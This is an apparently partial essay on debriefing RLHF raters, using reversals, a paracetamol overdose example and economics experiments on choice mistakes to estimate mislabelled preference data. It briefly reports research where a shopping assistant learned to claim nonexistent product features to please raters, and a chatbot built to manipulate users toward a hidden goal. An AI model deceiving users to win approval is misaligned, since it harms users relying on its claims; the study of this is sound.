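# Showing Raters the Truth After They Judge: What Preference Reversals Say About Mistaken Labels

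## What it means to show raters the truth and ask them again

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and train the chatbot to write the sort of answer that raters tend to choose. The method is useful because most people can tell which of two answers they like more, even though hardly anyone can write down a formula for a good one. But errors that raters overlook can end up in the finished model.

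A debriefing study tries to find out how much raters overlook. The rater first judges a pair of replies. A researcher then reveals something the rater may not have known, such as the correct answer or an error in one of the replies, and asks the rater to choose again between them. Although neither inference is certain, a rater who switches probably made a mistake the first time, and one who doesn't may simply not have cared much about the flaw.

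### From choices to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then gather preference labels, each recording which of two answers a rater picked, and use them to train a reward model. This second model scores any answer by how much raters would probably like it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

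Most reward models rest on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. One rater may pick A for its clear layout and another because she believes its false central claim, but both choices raise r(A) by the same amount.

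The standard version of the recipe comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors and trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

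Developers now combine RLHF with other techniques, including rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem, and AI judges supply some of the labels that people used to. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also says that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative. This matters for debriefing studies because a label that favours a flawed answer is not necessarily a mistake.

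### Two readings of the same label

Suppose a rater picks an answer that contains a false statement. Her label is the same whether she missed the error or noticed it and still thought the answer was clearer and more useful than the other one.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to work out what drives people's overall scores. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in 900 outputs, and a different group rated the same outputs for quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusals to answer lowered it most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, which could mean that people care little about facts or that they don't check them.

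A second experiment points at least partly to the failure to check. The researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful reading of 300 examples. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, especially when the writing was assertive. The experiment doesn't show how the people scoring quality would have reacted if someone had pointed out the errors.

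The same gap appears when the errors are deliberate. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted mistakes into one answer of each pair. Three human annotators then compared them. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of judgments, the annotators agreed with the intended ranking 76.83% of the time on average, so they chose the answer with the inserted mistakes about 23% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that an annotator can easily miss one false statement among many and judge by writing style instead. That is plausible, but the 23% could also include cases where an annotator saw the mistake and preferred the answer anyway.

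### When a label counts as a mistake

A label is mistaken if the rater would not have given it if they had known the relevant facts and their tastes had stayed the same. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck apply a similar idea to choices between lotteries, where they count a choice as a mistake if people want to revise it once they see that it breaks a rule they endorse.

Disagreement with an expert is a poor test of whether a label is mistaken, though it would be easier than asking raters again and much existing data would allow it. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. That figure can't be read as a crowd error rate, because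 the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons across the dataset. Experts also often have different priorities from laypeople, and a layperson who wants a shorter explanation has made no mistake by choosing it. The test can miss real mistakes too, since a rater and an expert can agree on a label because both overlooked the same error.

The counterfactual definition has difficulties. No study can reveal every relevant fact, so a reversal (a second choice that contradicts the first) shows at most that the label was mistaken with respect to the one fact revealed. A more serious problem is that some raters may have no settled preference for the facts to correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without holding any real opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators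 from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no view about which of two greetings is friendlier, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen with full information. This problem seems much less serious for something like a dangerous factual error, which is one reason to begin with such a case.

### One rater and a wrong dose

A user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. Answer A is warm and well organised. It explains what the drug does, recommends water and rest, and gives the limit as twelve 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. Answer B, in two flat sentences, gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, with no more than eight in 24 hours.

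Answer B matches the NHS's *About paracetamol for adults*. The limit of twelve tablets in answer A is far too high, since twelve tablets contain 6 grams and the maximum is 4 grams.

A rater reads both answers and picks A. That choice is plausible, since *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that participants judged low-accuracy AI answers to medical questions to be about as valid, trustworthy and complete as answers from doctors. After recording the label, the researcher shows the rater the NHS limit beside the line in answer A that contradicts it. The researcher then shows the same two answers again and repeats the original question, "Which one do you prefer?"

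Some raters will have picked B to begin with, so the study can end in four ways.

| First choice | Second choice | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong dose) | B | A reversal. The rater had not known about the error and minds it, so the first label was probably mistaken. |
| A (wrong dose) | A | A kept choice. The error matters less to the rater than the answer's other qualities, or the rater distrusts the correction or dislikes backing down. |
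| B (right dose) | B | The label stands. The rater may have known the dose, or may just have wanted a short answer. |
| B (right dose) | A | Hard to explain by the revealed fact. A slip, a misreading or a weak preference is more likely. |

Only raters who first picked A, the answer with the verified flaw, have a label to take back. Their labels are called exposed labels. A reversal rate can be calculated over exposed labels or over all labels, and both rates are correct but measure different things. If 40 out of 100 raters pick A and 20 of them switch, then half of the exposed labels reversed, but only a fifth of all labels did.

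The raters in the last row of the table have just learned that their choice was the accurate one, so their switching gives a rough idea of how much people waver for no good reason. People can waver a lot. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days picked the same side only 68.0% of the time. A single reversal in the paracetamol study is therefore evidence of a mistaken label, but not proof.

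### Why the same person has to answer twice

A researcher could avoid asking anyone twice by using two groups. Say 100 raters judge the paracetamol pair without help and 60 of them pick A. Another 100, recruited the same way, see the NHS limit first, and 35 pick A. The information has evidently reduced the share who pick A by about 25 percentage points.

The two groups cannot show how many people would change their minds. Let x be the number in every hundred who would switch from A on learning the limit, and y the number who would switch to A. The experiment gives only the difference, x − y = 25. If y is zero, x is 25, and 25 of the 60 labels for A (42%) were mistakes. If y is 35, its highest possible value here, x is 60 and every label for A was a mistake.

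Raters are unlikely to switch to the answer with the overdose after learning the correct drug dose, so it is reasonable to set y near zero and accept the 42%. Other facts can move raters in both directions. A note that one answer draws mainly on conservative sources will put some raters off and attract others. These shifts could cancel out, making the groups look identical even though many individuals would have switched.

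Even a trustworthy value of x doesn't identify which labels are mistaken. A developer who wants to remove those labels from a training set needs to know, and so does a researcher who suspects that hurried raters reverse more often than careful ones. Asking the same rater before and after the correction provides this information. But the rater remembers the first answer, and may stick to it to be consistent, or may drop it because the correction looks like a hint about what the researcher wants to hear.

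### The older "preference reversal"

In psychology and economics, "preference reversal" has meant something else since the 1970s. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same amount.

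Participants said which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named a selling price for each bet separately. Many chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough, while a straight choice offers no such starting point. Economists took the result seriously, and *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* reports experiments designed to discredit it.

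Participants in these experiments learned nothing new about the bets before giving their second answer. Only the form of the question changed, from choosing between bets to pricing them. In a debriefing study, the form of the question stays the same, but the rater gets new information. The two kinds of reversal are easy to confuse because both now appear in work on RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues, for instance, cite the bet experiments as evidence that people construct preferences as they go.

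One part of the 1971 study does look like a debriefing. After an experiment with real payouts, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 participants, explained that their answers were inconsistent, and pressed them to change an answer. Six did so after a little persuasion, and two refused. The other three gave in only after hearing about a "money pump", a series of trades at the participant's own stated prices that loses him points in every round.

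In the transcript of one interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student preferred to play the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. After losing 149 points in one round of the money pump, he laughed and conceded that the pattern "ain't so good", but still insisted that he would be happier playing the safe bet. This is a kind of kept choice, although the interviewer had confronted him with a conflict among his own answers rather than a fact about the world. She also told him that she was pushing him very hard, so some of the participants who did change their answers may have been yielding to pressure from her rather than being persuaded by the argument.

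### What the answer decides

If most people who pick the wrong paracetamol answer switch after seeing the correct limit, the raters lacked information, and the remedy is to tell them more before they judge. Developers could attach fact-checks, allow more time, or hire people who know the subject. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think that better-informed feedback would also improve the trained model. They trained shopping assistants on two kinds of feedback, one given straight after the conversation and the other after the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. They scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

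With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero, and the assistant learned to claim features the products didn't have. When feedback came after the outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together. A language model played the customers who gave the training feedback, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often human raters are fooled.

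If most raters keep answer A because they like it better, fact-checks will not help. The reward model would be representing its raters faithfully, and the chatbot would go on recommending overdoses in friendly, well-organised answers. A rater can forgive a wrong dose in an answer she likes because she will not be taking the tablets herself. A developer would then have to ask whether pleasing raters is the right target, or whether some things, such as a dose, should have to be correct no matter what raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged how narrow the target is, writing that their procedure aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers.

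## Experiments that first asked people whether their choices were mistakes

Economists asked people to reconsider their choices decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human preferences. They had noticed that people regularly break the textbook rules of rational choice, and they wanted to know whether people do so by accident or because they disagree with the rules. As in a debriefing study, people in these experiments chose first and reconsidered afterward.

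### Savage and the lottery tickets

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage went to a conference in Paris to present a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of the axioms (basic rules) of his own theory.

Savage included a version of the problem in his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each gamble pays as follows.

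| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage, like many people, preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, which seems too good to risk, whereas Gambles 3 and 4 will both probably pay nothing, so one might as well go for the bigger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage's sure-thing principle therefore implies that anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

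After looking at the gambles this way, Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He also admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first choices (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

Savage could not have worked out from the principle alone which of his choices was wrong. He could also have satisfied it by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about someone who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. At least one of the three choices has to change, but an economist who wants to correct the inconsistency needs to know how the person made each choice.

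The economist Itzhak Gilboa later proposed a general test along the lines of Savage's experience. Behavior is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after someone explains the analysis to her. By that test, whether Savage's principle is a good one depends partly on how other people respond to the argument for it.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave participants decisions designed to make them break rules like Savage's, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, conclude from this and similar experiments that people often revise their choices to fit the rules. But an interviewer can easily favour one answer without meaning to, so it is hard to know why people change their answers in a conversation.

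Paul Slovic, who had earlier run the bet experiments with Lichtenstein, did a more structured study with Amos Tversky in 1974. Participants chose between gambles like Allais's, read prepared arguments about the choices, and then chose again. Few changed their minds, and the most common pattern still broke the sure-thing principle. The study had only 29 participants and no real money at stake, so it couldn't settle the question. But it was a problem for Savage, because most people who broke his rule didn't come to see that as an error.

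### Choosing the rules first

Someone who hears an expert explain a rule may change a choice out of embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any choices the rules applied to. A participant who later broke a rule she had chosen was contradicting her own earlier decision, and had no expert to give in to.

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered 18 rules. For each rule, they could have the researchers apply it for them or make the relevant choice themselves, and the decision could affect their earnings. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If the researchers drew this rule for payment, the participant would choose between lotteries A and B and then between B and C. If she had selected the rule and picked A and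 then B, she would automatically get A rather than C. If she had not selected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself.

Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six, the control axioms, were their opposites. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C gets C rather than A. Nielsen and Rehbeck added six meaningless rules about unrelated lotteries to make participants less likely to notice that the other rules came in pairs.

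Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked from earlier studies to produce as many violations as possible. Finally, each participant saw every case in which her lottery choices violated a rule she had selected, with a neutrally worded note on what she would have received under the rule. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

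Participants wanted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. Wanting an axiom did not make participants more likely to follow it, since those who had selected one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference small enough to be chance. In the 468 clashes with standard axioms, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom 13% of the time, left the inconsistency in place 37% of the time, and made some other change 3% of the time.

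The results varied a lot from one rule to another.

| Rule | What it requires | Clashes | Choice changed to fit | Rule dropped | Left inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way whenever you face the same pair. | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B. | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C. | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
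| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a component, swapping it for another shared one should not alter your choice. | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you prefer A to B, keep that preference when both are mixed with C in the same proportions. | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Prefer a lottery that gives a better chance of beating any given amount. | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

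Dominance accounts for more than 40% of the clashes, partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck asked four questions about it and only one about branch independence. Of the people who had selected the dominance rule, 85% broke it at least once. Weighting the six rules equally would raise the share of clashes in which participants changed their choices from 47% to about 57%. The 47% therefore depends on which questions the researchers asked and is not a general rate at which people regret their choices.

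### What the safeguards can and cannot rule out

The choice of rules affected participants' earnings, so they had a reason not to approve a rule merely because it sounded sensible. People also tend to dislike having others choose for them, so selecting a rule is stronger evidence of approval than agreeing with it in a questionnaire. The opposite rules identify participants who would agree to anything or who select rules to save effort.

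At the revision stage, participants could resolve a conflict in either direction, so anyone who wanted to please the researchers would have had trouble guessing what they hoped for. Participants could also leave their answers unchanged, so nobody had to invent a change of mind. Both the original and revised answers could count for payment, which gave participants reason to take both seriously.

The opposite rules also gave a rough idea of how readily people change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted. In 124 clashes with an opposite rule, participants changed their lottery choices to fit it 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. Subtracting the 20% from the 47% may not isolate genuine correction, because people who select a silly rule may be unusually careless or confused. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore looked separately at people who had selected both an axiom and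 its opposite. They changed their choices in 40% of clashes with the axiom and 19% of clashes with the opposite, so the gap remained.

The safeguard worked much less well online. In a second experiment, 500 people recruited through Prolific completed a shorter version covering only the independence axiom. They changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31% of clashes, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers online. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to debrief online raters, because sensible corrections were no more persuasive than senseless ones in this experiment.

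Tiredness may explain why participants left some inconsistencies alone. They left 31% unrevised at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where turning down a rule cost $1, participants selected more rules and so had more inconsistencies to work through. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck also worried that participants would tire, so they did not let people revise choices that broke no rule. As a result, the experiment did not directly measure how often people would change an answer simply because they could.

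### Later experiments disagree

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a 451-person replication that concentrated on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. They also found that people treat violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for the other four axioms. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a more complicated axiom even when someone points it out.

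The opposite rules in the original experiment gave similar results. Participants changed their choices to fit the irrelevant-alternatives axiom in 78% of clashes with it, and to fit its opposite in 14%. For transitivity the figures were 66% and 0%. For dominance they were 29% and 44%, so participants revised more often to fit the unappealing opposite, although there were only 16 clashes with it. Consistency looks like an exception, at 79% and 43%, but the second figure comes from just seven clashes.

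Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) came to a much less favourable conclusion about the axioms in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, first circulated in 2024. They tested four of the six rules on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules because critics had suggested that nonsense rules make ordinary ones look better. They also let participants revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and displayed the lotteries in a way that made it easier to see why someone might want to break a rule. In one problem, a person who follows the dominance rule has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. Someone who would hate to regret their choice in this way might break the rule on purpose.

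On average, participants wanted the four rules 61% of the time, from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing and obeying the rule, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 cases (237 people times four rules) met one of these definitions, and 30% of those were mistakes. Most of the remaining cases involved no violation, and about 16% of the total were too ambiguous to classify.

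Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which people each study counted. The earlier experiment offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, while the German team included people who had never wanted the rule. When the German team left those people out, the share of violations classed as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. A debriefing study must similarly choose whether to report reversals as a share of exposed labels or of all labels.

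The German classification would tend to count tired or indifferent people as having broken a rule on purpose. Participants who had rejected the rule from the start could be classed as intentional by doing nothing at the revision stage, while being classed as mistaken required changing a choice. Herweg and colleagues reply that 29% of the intentional cases involved a change of mind about the rule, compared with 3% of the mistakes. This helps, but the other 71% of intentional cases remain open to the same doubt.

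### Correction or deference

Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that a person's revised choice is the better guide to what she wants, because she makes it with strictly more information. She can now see the rule and her choices side by side. Daniel Benjamin, Miles Kimball and Mark Fontana object that a plausible rule is already an argument for following it, and that nobody in the experiment argues for breaking it.

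The economists Humphrey and Kruse tested how people choose after seeing an argument against their first choice. Their method goes back to Slovic and Tversky's direct confrontation, and Herweg and colleagues describe it as the main alternative to Nielsen and Rehbeck's. In the experiment, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then saw Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it saw Allais's argument for breaking it, before everyone chose again.

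Before the arguments, 87 people obeyed the principle, and afterwards 86 did. The total barely changed, but 32 of the 60 people who had broken the principle now obeyed it, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now broke it. Comparisons of two separate groups are hard to interpret because opposite changes like these can cancel out, but the changes are visible here because each person answered twice.

Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its audience and Allais's persuaded 36%. This difference suggests that people paid some attention to the content, since the shares should have been similar if people merely did what the latest argument recommended. But none of the participants repeated the choices without an argument, so we can't tell how many of the 65 switches would have happened anyway. Savage's own change of mind also looks less conclusive, because more than a third of the people who agreed with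 him could be talked out of it.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online data, participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices in 36% of clashes and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for people who dropped the rule. Quick agreement could be deference, or it could mean that the person clearly prefers the rule. One participant described something in between, writing that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". A person like that may be using the rule to settle a question on which she had no firm view.

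The evidence that people were correcting genuine mistakes is fairly good for simple rules such as transitivity, where they corrected violations of the real rule and ignored the fake one. For the more complicated rules, the experiments can't distinguish people who disagree with the rule from people who don't understand the explanation.

### Misunderstanding a choice and choosing badly

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, including Nielsen, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a choice can fall short of what a person wants. In a characterization failure, she misunderstands the options or their consequences. In an optimization failure, she understands both but still doesn't pick the option that is best by her own standards, perhaps because she used a shortcut or ignored some alternatives.

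A researcher can find the first kind of failure by asking people what they think will happen, but the second kind is harder to detect. In one set of tasks, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to write down the possible payments and their probabilities before choosing. Some tasks involved no risk, and participants needed only a little arithmetic to see which option paid more. Still, many poor choices came from people who had filled in the payments correctly, so checking their understanding would have missed these errors.

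A third possibility is that the person has the wrong goals, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove this. They discuss the claim that people drink too much sugary soda because they care too little about their health. A researcher might show that soda drinkers don't know the risks, but that would be evidence of a misunderstanding rather than wrong goals. If the drinkers know all the consequences and still think the pleasure is worth it, repeating the facts won't prove them wrong.

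Savage's error doesn't fit neatly into the first category, because he knew every prize and probability. A rater who overlooks a wrong dose in an AI answer does fit, because she is mistaken about what she is choosing. Showing her the correct dose should clear up the misunderstanding, but she may still choose badly afterwards, so even if she keeps her original choice, she may not have thought it through.

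### From lotteries to AI answers

Researchers studying how people rate AI answers can reuse several features of these experiments. They can keep the first label on record, use neutral wording, and make it as easy to keep a choice as to change it. They can also include a sham reveal, in which they report a flaw that is trivial or absent. As with the opposite rules in these experiments, raters have no good reason to defer to it.

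The people in the lottery experiments, however, had all the prizes and probabilities in front of them from the start. They learned only that some of their decisions were inconsistent, which they could fix in more than one way. The rater in the paracetamol example learns that the daily limit is 4 grams, a fact about the world that anyone can check and that counts against one particular answer. If she then switches to the answer with the safe dose, it is much clearer which of her choices was the mistake and what caused it.

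The disadvantage is that the rater now faces an authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck took care to confront participants only with rules they had picked themselves, whereas a rater sees a correction chosen by the researcher and backed by the NHS. A researcher could restore some of the original protection by asking raters, before they see any answers, whether they would ever want to prefer one that gives an unsafe dose. A rater who says no and then picks the overdose has gone against her own standard as well as the official limit.

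## Choosing the comparisons, the facts to reveal and the second question

Nielsen and Rehbeck chose every lottery in their experiment and knew in advance which rules people might break. A researcher who studies chatbots usually starts with labels on thousands of unrelated questions, many of which have no right answer. The researcher must find pairs of responses with a fact worth revealing, then reveal it without pushing raters toward one response. Few studies have done all of this with preference labels, so the eight steps below draw on research on surveys, advertising, AI advice and manipulation.

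Seemingly minor details, such as the wording and layout of the screens, can change the results. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat collecting preference labels as a kind of survey, and survey answers depend partly on both. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ strikingly in how they choose raters, word instructions and combine answers, and their technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none. Anyone who runs a debriefing study should at least publish the exact screens that raters saw.

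### 1. Sample the labels

A random sample is the simplest choice because its results apply to the whole dataset, but most of the sample may be impossible to test.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked the facts in 50 randomly chosen conversations from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries. Most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

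At that rate, a researcher would need about 2,500 conversations to get 100 labels of this kind. These would contain about 600 responses with factual claims. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to half an hour per claim, so checking just one claim in each response could take 300 hours. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the true share could easily be 1% or 13%. The conversations also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer plain errors, which would make testable labels rarer.

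To save effort, a researcher can oversample suspect labels, such as those on health questions or those that favour an answer flagged by an automated fact-checker. The researcher then has to record each label's chance of selection and use it to weight the results. If the sample includes one in ten of the suspect labels and one in a hundred of the others, each suspect label represents ten labels in the dataset and each of the others represents a hundred. Without these weights, the results are not reliable for the dataset as a whole. Some of the sample should still come from the unsuspected labels, since the fact-checker will miss some errors.

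The researcher should report how many labels remained after each stage: how many were in the sample, how many involved a factual claim, how many of those claims someone could verify, and how many labels favoured the flawed answer. A 70% reversal rate matters much less if it applies to 4% of a dataset than if it applies to half.

Another drawback of old datasets is that the original raters, who would have to answer a second time, may be unreachable. If they are, the researcher has to hire new people to label the pairs, and the results describe the new labels rather than the ones in the dataset.

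### 2. Find a checkable difference, or make one

The flaw in an answer can be a natural error, which a model made by itself, or one that the researcher planted.

Natural errors are realistic but take a lot of work to collect. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) labelled errors in 900 answers from two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They designed tasks that were hard for the models but easy enough for people to check, such as writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements. The work still took 14 expert annotators 90 hours. Kamoi and colleagues rejected mistakes that a model is told to make, because they thought such mistakes could not test error detection under realistic conditions.

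When researchers plant a flaw, they know exactly what is wrong and can vary how serious it is, but the flaw may be too easy to spot. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, with a chatbot that gave advice while pursuing a hidden objective. In interviews with 12 people, an early version was often so blatant that participants recognised the manipulation without help. The researchers made it subtler before the main study.

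A planted flaw can also make the second choice too easy. If two answers are identical except for the dose of a drug, hardly anyone who learns of the error will still prefer the wrong one. The researcher would find out that raters had missed the error, but not how they weigh accuracy against warmth or clarity. To study that trade-off, the researcher needs a flawed answer with a real advantage, like the friendly tone and good organisation of answer A in the paracetamol example.

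Natural errors are better for estimating how many labels in a dataset are mistaken, while planted errors are more useful for comparing ways of revealing the same flaw.

### 3. Verify the fact and check that it matters

The people who verify a pair should read both answers in full, because a rater who is told only about an error in answer A is misled if answer B also contains one. Ideally, two people check each pair separately, without knowing which answer the rater chose.

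Kamoi and colleagues limited themselves to four kinds of error that annotators could judge objectively: faulty reasoning, failure to follow an explicit instruction, departures from a text supplied with the question, and false statements about the world. They left out judgments on which competent people disagree, such as whether a summary covers the most important points. The same limits would suit a debriefing study.

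Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source for it within 30 minutes. That is sensible for a rough count, but a researcher shouldn't tell a rater that a claim is false merely because nobody could confirm it. Reputable sources can also be wrong. The same fact-check found "zombie statistics", dubious figures that keep circulating and that even Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeats, so checkers should trace a figure to its origin where they can.

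The error also has to matter to someone asking the question. Most of the false statements in the 50 conversations were plausible, and many were numbers that were slightly off. A rater may care about truth and still keep an answer after learning that it gets a city's population wrong by 2%. The researcher can ask people outside the study how much each error would matter and report reversals separately for minor and serious errors.

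Finally, some raters won't accept the correction. In PRISM, 1,500 people described how an AI model should behave, and 49% mentioned truthfulness, more than any other quality. But some of them wanted expert consensus, and others wanted unpopular facts. One user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the accurate replies as propaganda. A rater like this might keep a false answer because she thinks it is true, so after the second choice, the researcher should ask raters whether they believed the correction.

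### 4. Choose what to reveal

A researcher can reveal the correct answer, the place where an answer goes wrong, the consequence of following it, or a hidden motive behind it.

| What the rater learns | Example | What it adds | How it can steer her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The limit is eight tablets in 24 hours. | The missing fact | Only a little, but she may not connect the fact to answer A. |
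| Location of the flaw | A highlight marks "twelve tablets" in answer A. | Certainty that she sees the contradiction | One line may outweigh everything else, and the unmarked answer may look flawless. |
| Consequence | Twelve tablets are an overdose and can damage the liver. | The reason the error matters | Fear, or hindsight about how the advice turned out |
| Hidden motive | The chatbot had instructions to promote one brand of painkiller. | A reason to distrust the advice | Resentment, even if the advice is sound |

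For factual errors, it usually works best to show raters both the correct answer and the location of the flaw. If they see only the correct answer, some will overlook the flawed line again, and a highlight alone doesn't explain what is wrong. Describing the error's consequence is harder. A rater who knows little about paracetamol can't judge how much the error matters unless she is told that an overdose is dangerous. But a story about one user who ended up in hospital may lead her to judge the answer by that user's bad luck, so a general statement of the risk is safer. The researcher could also tell a randomly chosen half of the raters about the consequence and measure how much it changes their judgments.

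Merely displaying information can encourage people to rely on it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues demonstrated this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple computer game about a delivery vehicle. Each move loses a point, each coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

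A path's partial return is the total points the vehicle collects along it. Its regret is the number of points the vehicle gives up compared with the best possible play. These two measures can rank paths differently. For example, one path of three moves might collect two coins but lead away from the destination, while another collects nothing and heads straight there. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so the path with the coins looks better. But it leaves the vehicle six squares farther from the destination, which makes it four points worse in the end.

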